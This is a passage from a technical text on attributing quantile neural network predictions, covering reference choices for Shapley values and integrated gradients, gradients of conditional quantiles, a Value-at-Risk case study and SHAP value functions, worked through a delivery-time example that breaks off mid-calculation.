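Suppose their auction example has a second bid of 900 beside the one of 1,100, and the price is f = max(P_1, P_2). With both bids set to zero at the reference, the first bidder adds 1,100 to the price if the method reveals her bid first and 200 if it reveals it second. The second bidder adds 900 if his bid is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second. The Shapley values are the averages, 650 and 450. The seller, however, wants to know who is responsible for the gain of 100 above the minimum price of 1,000. The second bidder bid less than that minimum, so the sensible answer is 100 for the first bidder and nothing for the second.

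Subtracting 1,000 from the output does not produce this answer. The derivative of a constant is zero, so g has the same gradients as f and therefore the same integrated gradients. In a Shapley value the constant cancels:

[v(S ∪ {i}) − ỹ] − [v(S) − ỹ] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The attributions are still 650 and 450. They add up to 1,100 because g rises from −1,000 at the reference to 100 at the actual bids. To divide only the 100 above zero, the analyst has to change either the reference or the function.

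A new starting point must be an input where g is zero, which Letzgus and colleagues call a root point. There are usually many, and they can give different results. If both bids are 1,000 at the reference, the Shapley values are 100 and 0, as desired. If the bids there are 0 and 1,000, the values are 150 and −50, because the second bidder now appears to have lowered his offer. Averaging the attributions over several root points makes them depend less on any one choice but takes more computation.

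The alternative is to keep the old starting point and clip the function:

g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

This function is zero when both bids are zero. The first bidder raises it by 100 in either order and the second never raises it, so the Shapley values are 100 and 0. Clipping works only if ỹ lies between the output at the reference and the prediction. Letzgus and colleagues state this condition as 0 ≤ ỹ ≤ f(x) for a reference output of zero. They warn that clipping may introduce its own bias, though a smaller one than a badly chosen root point would.

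The delivery example shows how clipping can distort the result. The long trip in heavy traffic has a predicted 0.9-quantile of 62.25 minutes, 7.25 more than a promise of 55. Starting from the short trip in light traffic, distance alone raises the prediction to 54.56 minutes and traffic alone raises it to 38.25. Neither passes 55, so the Shapley values split the 7.25 minutes equally, with 3.63 for each feature, even though distance adds 24 minutes to the unclipped prediction and traffic adds only 7.69. Integrated gradients of the clipped function keep the ratio of 24 to 7.69, so they assign 5.49 minutes to distance and 1.76 to traffic.

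### Changing the network instead

Letzgus and colleagues developed two further remedies for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the prediction back through the network and divides it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. LRP needs no reference input, but it depends on how the network is built. Subtracting ỹ changes only the bias of the last layer, which LRP typically leaves unexplained, so the attributions hardly change.

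The first remedy is retraining, in which the analyst trains a second network to reproduce f(x) − ỹ for cases whose predictions lie in a chosen band. Training could simply lower the last bias by ỹ and change nothing else, so Letzgus and colleagues suggest freezing that bias. Each new reference value requires another round of training. The second network may also compute the same outputs differently, in which case its attributions no longer describe the network in use. For a quantile head, squared error would be a suitable loss because the second network would copy the head's predictions rather than the recorded delivery times.

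The other remedy, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without any training. Letzgus and colleagues express the auction price as a small network, in which⁺ means that negative values become zero:

f = ½ · (P_1 + P_2)⁺ + ½ · (P_1 − P_2)⁺ + ½ · (P_2 − P_1)⁺

With bids of 1,100 and 900, the three neurons have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0. The first contributes 1,000 to the price and the second 100, so the price is attributed mostly to the sum of the bids and very little to their difference. Restructuring removes the part of each activation above a common level, which is set so that the removed parts contribute exactly ỹ. For ỹ = 1,000 the level is 100. The removed activations of 1,900 and 100 contribute 950 + 50 = 1,000, and each of the first two neurons contributes 50 from what remains. The second neuron, which distinguishes the bidders, now supplies half of the remaining total instead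 of one eleventh of the full price.

The rewritten network computes f(x) − ỹ exactly. Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it, so restructuring does not change their attributions. Restructuring also requires a layer of rectified linear units (neurons that output zero for negative inputs) followed by a linear layer, and the analyst must repeat it for every output, including each quantile head. A network that prevents quantiles from crossing by adding up nonnegative increments may not have a suitable last layer.

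### How well the remedies worked

Letzgus and colleagues tested retraining and restructuring on five small datasets: the maximum of eight random numbers, a linear problem, Friedman's artificial nonlinear problem, disease progression in 442 diabetes patients, and 506 house values in Boston. They trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on each. Their benchmark was the Shapley values of the clipped function, which are feasible to compute with at most 13 features. They also tried two simple corrections of ordinary LRP attributions. One subtracts an equal share of ỹ from every feature's attribution, and the other multiplies all attributions by the same factor so that they add up to f(x) − ỹ.

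The table gives the mean squared error for a reference value halfway between the output at an all-zero input and the highest prediction. Random attributions with the correct total would have an error of 1.

| Dataset | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
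| Boston | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Subtracting equal shares did far worse than random attributions in most settings, with errors as high as 47. Over all datasets and three reference values, restructuring had more than 22% less error than scaling, and retraining had 17% less error than scaling. But retraining beat restructuring in six of the fifteen settings.

These gains are moderate. On the Boston data with the highest reference value, even restructuring had an error of 0.61, more than half the error of random attributions. Clipped Shapley values, the standard of comparison, are also a convention, since they have the peculiarity seen in the delivery example. Neither remedy is needed when computing these values directly is practical, as both are intended for large networks with thousands of inputs.

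One such network estimates a person's age from a photograph. Letzgus and colleagues restructured it for reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. For a 96-year-old, nearly the whole face contributed to the difference from age 10, but the difference from age 80 came mainly from the area around the eyes. A distant reference produces large attributions for everything that separates the two cases, and these can hide the finer differences the user wants to know about.

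Their chemical example supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The network predicts the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms. With a reference of zero, the attributions assigned most of the energy to the atoms. After they retrained the network with an average energy per atom as the reference, the bonds stood out in the attributions, and stretching one bond visibly changed the attributions around it. However, the two networks also predicted different energy changes from the stretching (1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts), so the reference was not the only difference between them.

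### Real cases as the reference

Many inputs can have the right output, and the root-point approach doesn't specify which to use. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes using real observations whose predictions are close to the reference value. Most SHAP software already takes a background as input, which is a set of reference cases from which it draws values for the unknown features. The base value is the average prediction over the background, so the choice of background sets the reference value.

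Hentschel's standard choice of reference value, which he calls neutral, is the model's average prediction. He shows with a small example why the average input will not do as a substitute. Let

f(x) = (x_1 − 1)² + x_2

where both features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The average input is (0, 0), and its prediction is 1. The average prediction is 2, because the average of (x_1 − 1)² is 2 and the average of x_2 is 0. Attributions measured from the average input thus add up to f(x) − 1 instead of f(x) − 2, and more data would not close the gap.

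To construct the background, Hentschel sorts the observations by their predictions and takes a fixed number, say 100, that are closest to the neutral value. Their average prediction may still differ slightly from that value, so he shifts the selection up or down the sorted list until the average is as close to it as possible. The user can pass the selected observations to existing SHAP software unchanged.

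The next table shows the signed attributions in the example, averaged over many explained cases.

| Background | Average prediction of background | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One artificial neutral input | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| 100 random observations | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 101 observations near neutral | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The artificial input has the right prediction but lies where there are hardly any data, which explains the large offsetting attributions. The last two rows differ because the average of x_2 differs between their backgrounds. Since f is a sum of one-feature terms, the attribution of x_2 is its value minus that average. The average is zero over the whole population but positive among the neutral cases, whose predictions are near 2, because a typical x_1 near zero contributes only 1 and the rest must come from x_2. A typical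 case therefore has a lower x_2 than the neutral cases and receives a negative attribution when compared with them.

Random backgrounds also add noise. When Hentschel redrew the random background 1,000 times, the average attributions had a standard deviation of about 13% of their typical size. In a classifier of handwritten digits, attributions computed with two random backgrounds of 100 images shared an average of 92% of their ten most important pixels. The near-neutral background gives the same result every time for a given model and dataset, but that result isn't necessarily accurate. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to integrated gradients, which equal Shapley values when the model is a sum of one-feature terms. With a million observations, the averages in that paper are 0.44 and −0.44, so the averages from the background of 101 cases were off by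 0.18 and 0.12.

The usual way to average integrated gradients is to draw references from the whole population, a method called expected gradients. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) recommends it because any single reference makes its own values unimportant by definition. With a black image as the reference, black pixels always receive zero, and with a 2-kilometre order as the reference, so does the distance of every other 2-kilometre order. In the example, expected gradients explain the correct total, f(x) − 2, but give both features an average of zero. Hentschel argues that this explains the right gap but allocates it wrongly. His criticism holds only for the question he is asking, since comparing a case with randomly chosen cases is also legitimate. His practical argument is stronger. In this example, drawing from the whole population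 requires 3.83 times as many reference cases for the same precision, because those cases differ more from one another.

Hentschel states several limits. SHAP still combines features of the explained case with those of background cases, and the combination may be unrealistic even if both cases are real. If few predictions are near the reference value, the window has to be wider, and the analyst should report the remaining gap. If the reference value is outside the range of predictions, there is no suitable background. The method also doesn't measure how much the attributions would change if someone retrained the model on new data.

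### References for a quantile head

The reference value can be the average prediction, but Hentschel notes that the same construction works for any meaningful threshold, so a promised delivery time can also be used. For a 0.9 head and a promise of 55 minutes, the background consists of orders with a *predicted 0.9-quantile* near 55, rather than orders that actually took 55 minutes, because most of those would have had a higher or lower predicted 0.9-quantile.

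In the delivery example, the orders nearest to the 55-minute promise are long trips in light traffic, at 54.56 minutes. Using them as the background attributes 0 minutes to distance and 7.69 minutes to traffic for the long trip in heavy traffic. The total exceeds the required 7.25 because the background is 0.44 minutes below the promise. Clipping divided nearly the same amount equally between the two features. Both calculations are correct, but the background of real orders is more useful to a dispatcher because it shows that this order would just have met the promise at the 0.9 level in light traffic.

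A comparison with the same order's median of 52 minutes needs a different approach. The median and the 0.9-quantile belong to the same inputs, so no difference in features can account for the 10.25 minutes between them. Entering 52 as a fixed reference value would compare the order with *other* orders whose 0.9-quantile is near 52. The analyst has to explain the difference between the two heads as a function of its own:

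m(x) = Q_0.9(x) − Q_0.5(x)

Subtracting the median changes the attributions because the median, unlike a constant, varies with the inputs. The function m still needs a reference, such as its average over all orders, which is 6.41 minutes.

The most common reference value is the average prediction at the same quantile level, which is 46.41 minutes for the 0.9 head. It is the most common because ordinary SHAP uses it as the base value when the background represents all orders.

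| Question about the long trip in heavy traffic | Distance | Traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is its 0.9-quantile above the promised 55 minutes? | 0 | 7.69 | 7.69 |
| Why is its 0.9-quantile above the average 0.9-quantile? | 12.00 | 3.84 | 15.84 |
| Why is its margin above its own median larger than average? | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |

Integrated gradients, averaged over the same reference orders, give the same values, because both explained functions are linear in distance and traffic.

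The middle row also shows a weakness of judging a background only by its average. No order has a 0.9-quantile near 46.41, so the sliding window would select equal numbers of short trips in heavy traffic (38.25 minutes) and long trips in light traffic (54.56). Their average is exactly right, but each prediction is about 8 minutes off. This does no harm in a model without interactions between features, but in general an analyst should report the spread of the background's predictions as well as their average.

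In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel defines the neutral value more generally as the best constant prediction under the training loss. With squared error, this is the average outcome, which matches the average prediction of a well-calibrated model. With the pinball loss, it is the marginal quantile, which in the example is 55.2 minutes, almost 9 minutes above the average prediction. An order with a predicted 0.9-quantile of 50 minutes is therefore slow compared with the average prediction but fast compared with the 55.2 minutes a dispatcher would assume for an unknown order.

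## Computing gradients and integrated gradients of a quantile output

Once the analyst has fixed the scale and the reference, gradients require the least computation of any attribution, at one backward pass per head. For a quantile head, the gradient also estimates how fast that quantile of the outcome distribution moves when an input changes, a rate that depends on how many outcomes lie near the quantile.

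### The gradient of a conditional quantile

Let F(y | x) be the probability that the outcome is at most y for inputs x, and let f(y | x) be the density, here the probability per minute around y. For a continuous outcome, the conditional quantile satisfies

F(Q_τ(x) | x) = τ

for every x. If x_i rises slightly, the right side stays at τ, so the left side cannot change either. But x_i enters the left side twice, through the quantile and through the distribution itself. By the chain rule, these two changes must cancel:

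f(Q_τ(x) | x) · ∂Q_τ(x)/∂x_i + ∂F(y | x)/∂x_i = 0, with the last derivative taken at y = Q_τ(x)

Solving for the gradient gives

∂Q_τ(x)/∂x_i = − [∂F(y | x)/∂x_i] / f(y | x), at y = Q_τ(x)

Rothe and Wied (2016) take the same step in *Estimating Derivatives of Function-Valued Parameters in a Class of Moment Condition Models* to obtain quantile effects from models that estimate F directly.

In the delivery example, the 0.9-quantile for the long trip in heavy traffic is 62.25 minutes. Extra distance lowers the probability of arrival within that time at a rate of 8.8 percentage points per kilometre. Raising the time threshold increases the probability at a rate of 2.2 points per minute, which is the density at 62.25 minutes. To keep the probability at 0.9, the threshold has to rise by 8.8/2.2 = 4 minutes per kilometre.

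The formula becomes simpler if the inputs affect only the centre and the spread of the outcome. Suppose Y = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε, where the noise ε has the same distribution for all inputs, and let z_τ now be the τ-quantile of ε, whether or not it is normal. Then Q_τ(x) = μ(x) + z_τ · σ(x), and

∂Q_τ/∂x_i = ∂μ/∂x_i + z_τ · ∂σ/∂x_i

The first term is the location effect, and the second is the scale effect times a number that depends only on the quantile level. In the delivery example, where traffic is treated as a number between 0 and 1, the gradient is 4 for distance and 6 · z_τ for traffic.

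Many features affect both the centre and the spread of the outcome's distribution. Rothe and Wied simulate data from Y = X + (1 + X) · U, where U follows the standard logistic distribution, so the gradient of the τ-quantile with respect to X is 1 + log(τ/(1 − τ)). It is 3.20 at τ = 0.9, 1 at the median and −1.20 at τ = 0.1. For an example from real data, according to *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), work from 2019 showed that tighter financial conditions lower the low quantiles of future economic growth but hardly move the high ones. In a location-scale model, this happens if the centre falls while the spread widens, so that the two effects cancel at the high quantiles.

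### Sparse tails

Where outcomes are sparse, the size of the gradient depends on the numerator as well as the small density in the denominator. If a feature only shifts the distribution, ∂F/∂x_i equals −f · ∂μ/∂x_i, so the density cancels and the gradient is the same at every quantile. An extra kilometre then adds 4 minutes at both the median and τ = 0.99.

The gradient becomes large when a feature moves probability across a region with few outcomes. Suppose an order usually takes about 30 minutes, but with probability p the first delivery attempt fails and the order takes about 90 minutes. Both times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

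| Failure probability p | 0.9-quantile (minutes) | Gradient (minutes per percentage point of p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 0.3 |
| 9% | 36.9 | 1.1 |
| 9.9% | 39.2 | 9.0 |
| 11% | 86.0 | 1.5 |

As p rises from 9% to 11%, the quantile jumps from the range of normal deliveries to that of failed ones. A feature that raises p, such as an incomplete address, can therefore receive a negligible or a very large gradient, depending on how close the order is to the jump. Hardly any deliveries fall in the gap, so a network has little data from which to learn the exact shape of the curve there.

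Low density also makes gradients harder to estimate. In a linear quantile regression the coefficients are the gradients, and Rothe and Wied give the standard formula for their variance. If the density f at the quantile is the same for all inputs, the standard error is proportional to √(τ(1 − τ))/f. With normally distributed noise, the standard error is 1.4 times as large at τ = 0.9 as at the median, and 3 times as large at τ = 0.99. An analyst would then need about nine times as many deliveries to estimate the effect of distance on the 0.99-quantile as precisely as its effect on the median.

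Neural networks also have this problem. The theory in *Neural Networks for Partially Linear Quantile Regression* (2021) assumes that the density near the quantile stays above some positive constant, so that the true function is clearly separated from other candidate functions. A network can also predict the quantile accurately and still have an inaccurate gradient. For example, if a network adds 0.5 · sin(20 · distance) to the true quantile, its predictions are off by at most half a minute, which hardly affects the pinball loss. But its gradient is off by as much as 10 minutes per kilometre, when the true value is 4.

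### The effect on a quantile and the effect on a person

A gradient of 4 minutes per kilometre at τ = 0.9 is the rate at which the predicted 0.9 quantile of delivery time changes with distance. In general, it is not the effect of distance on a delivery that is slower than 90% of comparable deliveries, because a different delivery can be at that quantile after the feature changes. For example, if five deliveries with identical inputs are made in light traffic and then in heavy traffic, the slowest may not be the same one both times.

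| Delivery | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 |
| B | 25 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D | 35 | 35 |
| E | 40 | 40 |

The sorted times are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 minutes in light traffic and 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 in heavy traffic. Every quantile rises by 5 minutes, even though A takes 25 minutes longer and the other deliveries, including C, which was at the median, take the same time as before. If the deliveries had stayed in the same order, which statisticians call rank preservation, each would have taken 5 minutes longer. Under rank preservation, the effect on a quantile is also the effect on the case at that quantile.

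For very small changes, a weaker interpretation holds without rank preservation. Write the outcome as Y = m(x, ε), where ε now stands for everything about a case that the network does not observe, and suppose that the distribution of ε does not change with x_i. When x_i rises by a small amount δ, the probability of an outcome at or below y falls by about δ · f(y | x) times the average of ∂m/∂x_i among the cases at y. Substituting this into the gradient formula cancels the density:

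∂Q_τ(x)/∂x_i = average of ∂m(x, ε)/∂x_i among cases with inputs x and outcome Q_τ(x)

Hoderlein and Mammen introduced this average in 2007. *Structural Representations and Identification of Marginal Policy Effects* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) builds on it and proves a similar result for quantiles of a whole population. Suppose half of the orders at the 62.25-minute threshold travel by car and lose 10 minutes per unit of traffic, while the other half travel by bicycle and lose none. The gradient is then 5, which is correct for the group as a whole but not for either kind of order.

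If the assumption about ε fails, for example because the company sends its least experienced drivers out in heavy traffic, the gradient for traffic includes part of the effect of inexperience. Wang and colleagues derive the extra term that appears in this case for population quantiles. The gradient still correctly describes how the conditional quantile varies with traffic, so it validly explains the prediction, but it does not show what would happen if the roads were cleared.

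### The output and the loss have different gradients

Training software computes gradients of the pinball loss, and an analyst who reuses that code can easily explain the wrong quantity. For a prediction q and an outcome y, the chain rule gives

∂L_τ/∂x_i = −τ · ∂q/∂x_i if y > q, and (1 − τ) · ∂q/∂x_i if y < q

For the long trip in heavy traffic, the output's gradient with respect to distance is 4. The loss gradient with respect to distance is −3.6 if the delivery takes longer than 62.25 minutes and +0.4 if it takes less, so its sign is unknown when the prediction is made. One delivery in ten takes longer, so the average loss gradient is 0.1 × (−3.6) + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0. If the quantile head is correct, this average is zero for every feature, however important the feature is.

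The pinball loss can be used to measure how much the accuracy of the predictions depends on a feature. In *Neural networks for quantile claim amount estimation*, Laporta, Levantesi and Petrella (2023) trained networks on the yearly claims of 217,006 people with Italian health insurance. They then shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the loss rose. At τ = 0.8, age mattered most, followed by region. The rise in loss doesn't measure how many euros a feature adds to anyone's predicted quantile.

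Laporta and colleagues also plotted the average predicted quantile against age. It rises from about €500 for the youngest children to €1,500 at around 15, then falls to €700 at 25, which they explain by the cost of dental braces. The slope is positive at 10, zero near 15 and negative at 20, even though age raises the prediction most near 15.

### Average derivatives

Statisticians were averaging quantile gradients long before anyone applied saliency maps to deep networks. Chaudhuri, Doksum and Samarov (1997), in *On Average Derivative Quantile Regression*, proposed to describe the effect of the inputs on a conditional quantile by

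β_τ = average over x of w(x) · ∇Q_τ(x)

where ∇Q_τ(x) is the vector of partial derivatives and w(x) is a weight that the analyst chooses. The result is one number per feature, like the coefficients of a linear quantile regression, but the quantile function can have any smooth shape. They estimated that function with local polynomials and proved that, under regularity conditions, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A flexible estimate of the gradient at a single point converges more slowly, because fewer observations contribute to it.

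The average is easiest to interpret if the inputs act through a single weighted sum, Q_τ(x) = h(w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d), because the curve h then has no effect on the ratios between features, as with integrated gradients. Otherwise, positive and negative slopes can cancel. For example, if all ages from 0 to 25 were equally common, the average slope of the insurance curve would be about €8 a year, although the curve first rises by about €67 a year and then falls by €80 a year.

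*Conditional Quantile Processes based on Series or Many Regressors* (2011) extends the approach to averages over a subgroup and provides statistical inference for them. For predictions of the mean, *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* (2023) estimates the average slope without requiring a differentiable model, so it also works with tree-based methods. Averaging the gradients of conditional quantiles generally does not give the effect of a feature on the marginal quantile.

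### Plain saliency in a piecewise-linear network

Most of the networks discussed here use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which makes the output piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. Suppose a small network has learned this 0.9 head:

Q(distance, traffic) = 25 + 3 · distance + max(0, 2 · distance + 12 · traffic − 16)

In light traffic, the last term is zero up to a distance of 8 kilometres. For an order of 7.9 kilometres, the model predicts 48.7 minutes, and the gradient is 3 for distance and 0 for traffic. For an order of 8.1 kilometres, it predicts 49.5 minutes, but the gradient is 5 for distance and 12 for traffic. Changing from light to heavy traffic would add 11.8 minutes to the first prediction and 12 to the second, yet a saliency map would show traffic as irrelevant to the first order and as the most important feature of the second.

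The derivative does not exist exactly on a boundary, but Chronopoulos and colleagues point out that inputs almost never fall there and that software returns a usable value if they do. The jumps in the derivative between neighbouring pieces are a more serious problem. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) reports a similar instability in a weather-forecasting network, tested on 100 rainfall events. Small changes to the input moved the peak of the gradient map three to four times as far for forecasts five steps ahead as for forecasts one step ahead. The relative error of the forecasts stayed below 1.5%.

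### Integrated gradients on one head

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over all the pieces between the reference and the input. The head predicts 61 minutes for the long trip in heavy traffic (8 kilometres, traffic 1) and 31 minutes for the short trip in light traffic (2 kilometres, traffic 0). With the short trip as the reference, the attributions for the long trip have to add up to the difference, 30 minutes.

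Next come M evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two orders. At each point, the software runs a backward pass from the 0.9 head and stores the gradient. It then averages the M gradients and multiplies each component by the difference in that feature:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/M) · Σ ∂Q(x′ + (k/M)(x − x′))/∂x_i, summed over k = 1, …, M

At a fraction α of the way along the line, the distance is 2 + 6α and the traffic is α, so the term inside the maximum is 24α − 12. This term is negative on the first half, where the gradient is (3, 0), and positive on the second half, where the gradient is (5, 12). The average gradient is (4, 6), so the exact attributions are 6 × 4 = 24 minutes for distance and 1 × 6 = 6 minutes for traffic. The sum approaches these values as M grows.

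| Points M | Distance | Traffic | Total | Gap to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.00 | 12.00 | 42.00 | 12.00 |
| 5 | 25.20 | 7.20 | 32.40 | 2.40 |
| 25 | 24.24 | 6.24 | 30.48 | 0.48 |
| 101 | 24.06 | 6.06 | 30.12 | 0.12 |

The first row uses only the gradient at the input and overstates the total by 12 minutes. The last column is the completeness check, and for a quantile head the analyst can set the tolerance in minutes. A larger M narrows the gap, but *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of forecasts of Singapore's economic growth, notes that more points take more computing time.

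A gap that remains at high M usually means that the gradients and the predictions come from different functions. The analyst may have differentiated the log-quantile but compared the total with predictions in minutes, or left out a step that sorts the heads. Another common cause is a backward pass from all heads at once, which returns the gradient of their sum. In the original delivery example, the gradients for traffic at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are −7.69, 0 and 7.69. Their sum is zero, so traffic would receive no attribution.

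The check can pass even if the quantile or the gradients along the line are inaccurate. The midpoint of the line is the impossible 5-kilometre order in traffic of 0.5, where the training data did not constrain the gradient. The total attribution is more reliable than its division among the inputs: if the head is within half a minute of the true quantile at both ends, the difference between the two outputs is off by at most one minute, however irregular the gradients are along the way.

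The reference can also be an earlier version of the same case. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the forecasts that American banks make for stress tests and loan losses, with the previous run's inputs as the reference for the new run's. If an order's 0.9-quantile rises from 50 to 58 minutes within a quarter of an hour, integrated gradients can divide the 8 minutes among the inputs that changed. This works only if the network stayed the same, since retraining can change the prediction even if the inputs don't change.

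### Derivatives and SHAP values for Value-at-Risk

The study by Chronopoulos and colleagues is an early comparison of plain derivatives with SHAP values on a deep quantile network. It concerns Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will exceed with a small probability τ. The data are 9,053 daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from September 1985 to August 2020. Chronopoulos and colleagues trained ReLU networks to forecast VaR ten days ahead at τ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with four different sets of inputs:

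| Model | Inputs |
|---|---|
| GARCH | Volatility estimated with a standard statistical model |
| RiskMetrics | Volatility as a weighted average of past squared returns |
| Symmetric | Previous VaR and the size of the last return |
| Asymmetric | Previous VaR, last positive return and last negative return |

The test set for the forecasts was the last 2,000 days. The networks without an extra step for combining data of different frequencies had a root mean squared error 50% to 98% lower than that of a linear quantile regression. That measure suits forecasts of the mean better than forecasts of a quantile, but the networks also did better in most comparisons based on the pinball loss.

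They computed the derivative of the forecast VaR with respect to each input on every day of the whole sample, and compared it with SHAP values and with the constant coefficient of the linear model. The derivatives fluctuated around that coefficient and rose in crises. In the two models with volatility as their only input, they rose most in 1987, the year of the Black Monday crash, and also spiked clearly in 2008 and in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. SHAP values followed a similar pattern but varied more and over a wider range. Both methods ranked the previous VaR as the most important input in the models that included it. In the asymmetric model, negative returns had some influence and positive returns had almost none.

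Chronopoulos and colleagues conclude that derivatives are more stable than SHAP values, easier to interpret and available "at a fraction of the computational cost". The last claim is plausible, though they report no timings. For each day explained, a derivative takes one backward pass, while Deep SHAP takes one per reference case (*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, 2025). But the saving matters little for these models, because they have at most three inputs. That gives at most eight subsets of features, so even exact Shapley values take little computation.

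The comparison of stability is less convincing, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose VaR is 2.33 times volatility and volatility averages 1.2%. On a calm day with a volatility of 1%, the SHAP value is 2.33 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.5 percentage points, and on a crisis day with a volatility of 5% it is +8.9. The derivative is 2.33 on both days. SHAP values vary more because volatility varies, and they should, since they explain why the forecast is high on a particular day. In the GARCH and RiskMetrics models, by the efficiency property, the single SHAP value equals the forecast minus its average, so it varies as much as the forecast.

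A fairer comparison would plot SHAP values against the input rather than time. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) takes this kind of approach for a network that forecasts prices and trades, with the pattern a linear model would produce as the benchmark. Deviations from that pattern point to effects that the linear model misses.

Some of the other findings follow from the location-scale formula. If returns have a mean near zero and a spread of σ, VaR is −z_τ · σ and its derivative with respect to σ is −z_τ. For normally distributed returns this is 1.28 at τ = 0.1, 1.64 at 0.05 and 2.33 at 0.01, which matches the larger derivatives found at lower levels. The formula does not explain the spikes in 2008 and 2020, which imply that the same increase in volatility adds more to VaR when volatility is already high. But the slopes on those days are among the least certain,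 because there were few such days and the networks had been trained on them.

Later studies test parts of these conclusions. Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations*, measured the accuracy of attributions instead of their stability. They planted artificial patterns in four time-series datasets, including Dow Chemical Company sales, trained four deep forecasting models and explained three upper quantiles of the forecasts. A score of 0 means the planted pattern received only average importance, and a higher score means it stood out more. Across the 36 combinations of dataset, pattern and placement, integrated gradients averaged 0.36. SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input, and occlusion, which hides one feature at a time, both averaged 0.31. LIME, which fits a simple model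 around the input, averaged 0.28.

Kamarthi and colleagues did not test SHAP, so their results do not settle whether derivatives are better. The results do suggest that integrating along a path is worth the extra backward passes, although even the best method often missed the pattern. Deep quantile networks also do not always outperform linear models. *Reading the Room with AI* reports that a linear quantile regression with a penalty on large coefficients forecasts the risk of low economic growth as well as deep quantile networks do on the same data. When the two perform equally well, the linear model's constant gradient is as credible a description as the network's gradient, whose variation around that constant may be noise.

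## Computing SHAP values when the output is a quantile

A quantile network produces an output only for complete inputs, so to compute the subset values v(S), the analyst needs a rule for assigning a 0.9-quantile to an order when the distance is known but the traffic is not. SHAP software averages the network's predictions over the possible traffic conditions. If the network predicts a mean, that average is also the best prediction from the distance alone, but this is generally not true if it predicts a quantile.

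### Why averages of quantiles go wrong

Let m(x) be the mean delivery time for inputs x. If a dispatcher knows only the features in S, the mean time over all orders with those feature values is

E[Y | x_S] = E[m(X) | x_S]

This is the tower property, the fact that an overall mean equals the mean of the group means, weighted by group size. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, use it to explain why averages of predictions arise naturally when some features are missing. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves a stronger result for models that estimate a conditional mean or class probabilities. For a given distribution of the inputs, averaging over the unknown features is the only way to fill them in that obeys the laws of probability.

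The proof does not cover quantiles. For a quantile, the probabilities average correctly but the thresholds do not. For any threshold y,

P(Y ≤ y | x_S) = average of P(Y ≤ y | X) over the cases that share x_S

and the τ-quantile given x_S is the value of y at which this average reaches τ. Averaging the separate quantiles gives a different number. As Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2007), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, point out, conditional quantiles do not average up to the quantile of the whole population. The difference can even reverse a sign. In their wage data, unions have a positive effect on the conditional 90th percentile and a negative effect on the marginal one.

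A single quantile head does not contain enough information to compute the correct subset value. Suppose half of all orders are fast and half are slow, and a network correctly predicts 0.9-quantiles of 30 and 60 minutes for them. If fast orders are uniformly distributed between 21 and 31 minutes and slow ones between 51 and 61, the 0.9-quantile of all orders is 59 minutes. If the slow orders are instead uniformly distributed between 15 and 65 minutes, it is 55 minutes, although the two predictions and their average of 45 are unchanged.

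### The delivery example with both value functions

The order to explain is again the long trip in heavy traffic, with a 0.9-quantile of 62.25 minutes. Under the average-of-quantiles value function, the subset values are

v(nothing) = (30.56 + 38.25 + 54.56 + 62.25) / 4 = 46.41

v(distance) = (54.56 + 62.25) / 2 = 58.41

v(traffic) = (38.25 + 62.25) / 2 = 50.25

v(both) = 62.25

The Shapley formula for two features then gives

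φ_distance = ½ · (58.41 − 46.41) + ½ · (62.25 − 50.25) = 12.00

φ_traffic = ½ · (50.25 − 46.41) + ½ · (62.25 − 58.41) = 3.84

This is what ordinary SHAP software returns. But the starting point of 46.41 minutes is only about the 56th percentile of deliveries, not the 90th. All short trips in light traffic take less time than that, as do 98.9% of short trips in heavy traffic, 0.3% of long trips in light traffic and 24.2% of long trips in heavy traffic. These four shares average 55.9%.

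Under the quantile-given-subset value function, v(S) is the threshold at which the share of deliveries that take no longer, averaged over the orders still possible, reaches 90%. The next table gives these thresholds and the share for each kind of order still possible.

| The dispatcher knows | v(S) in minutes | Short, light | Short, heavy | Long, light | Long, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.20 | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 65.5% |
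| Distance | 58.74 | – | – | 100% | 80% |
| Traffic | 58.73 | – | 100% | – | 80% |
| Both | 62.25 | – | – | – | 90% |

The Shapley formula stays the same:

φ_distance = ½ · (58.74 − 55.20) + ½ · (62.25 − 58.73) = 3.53

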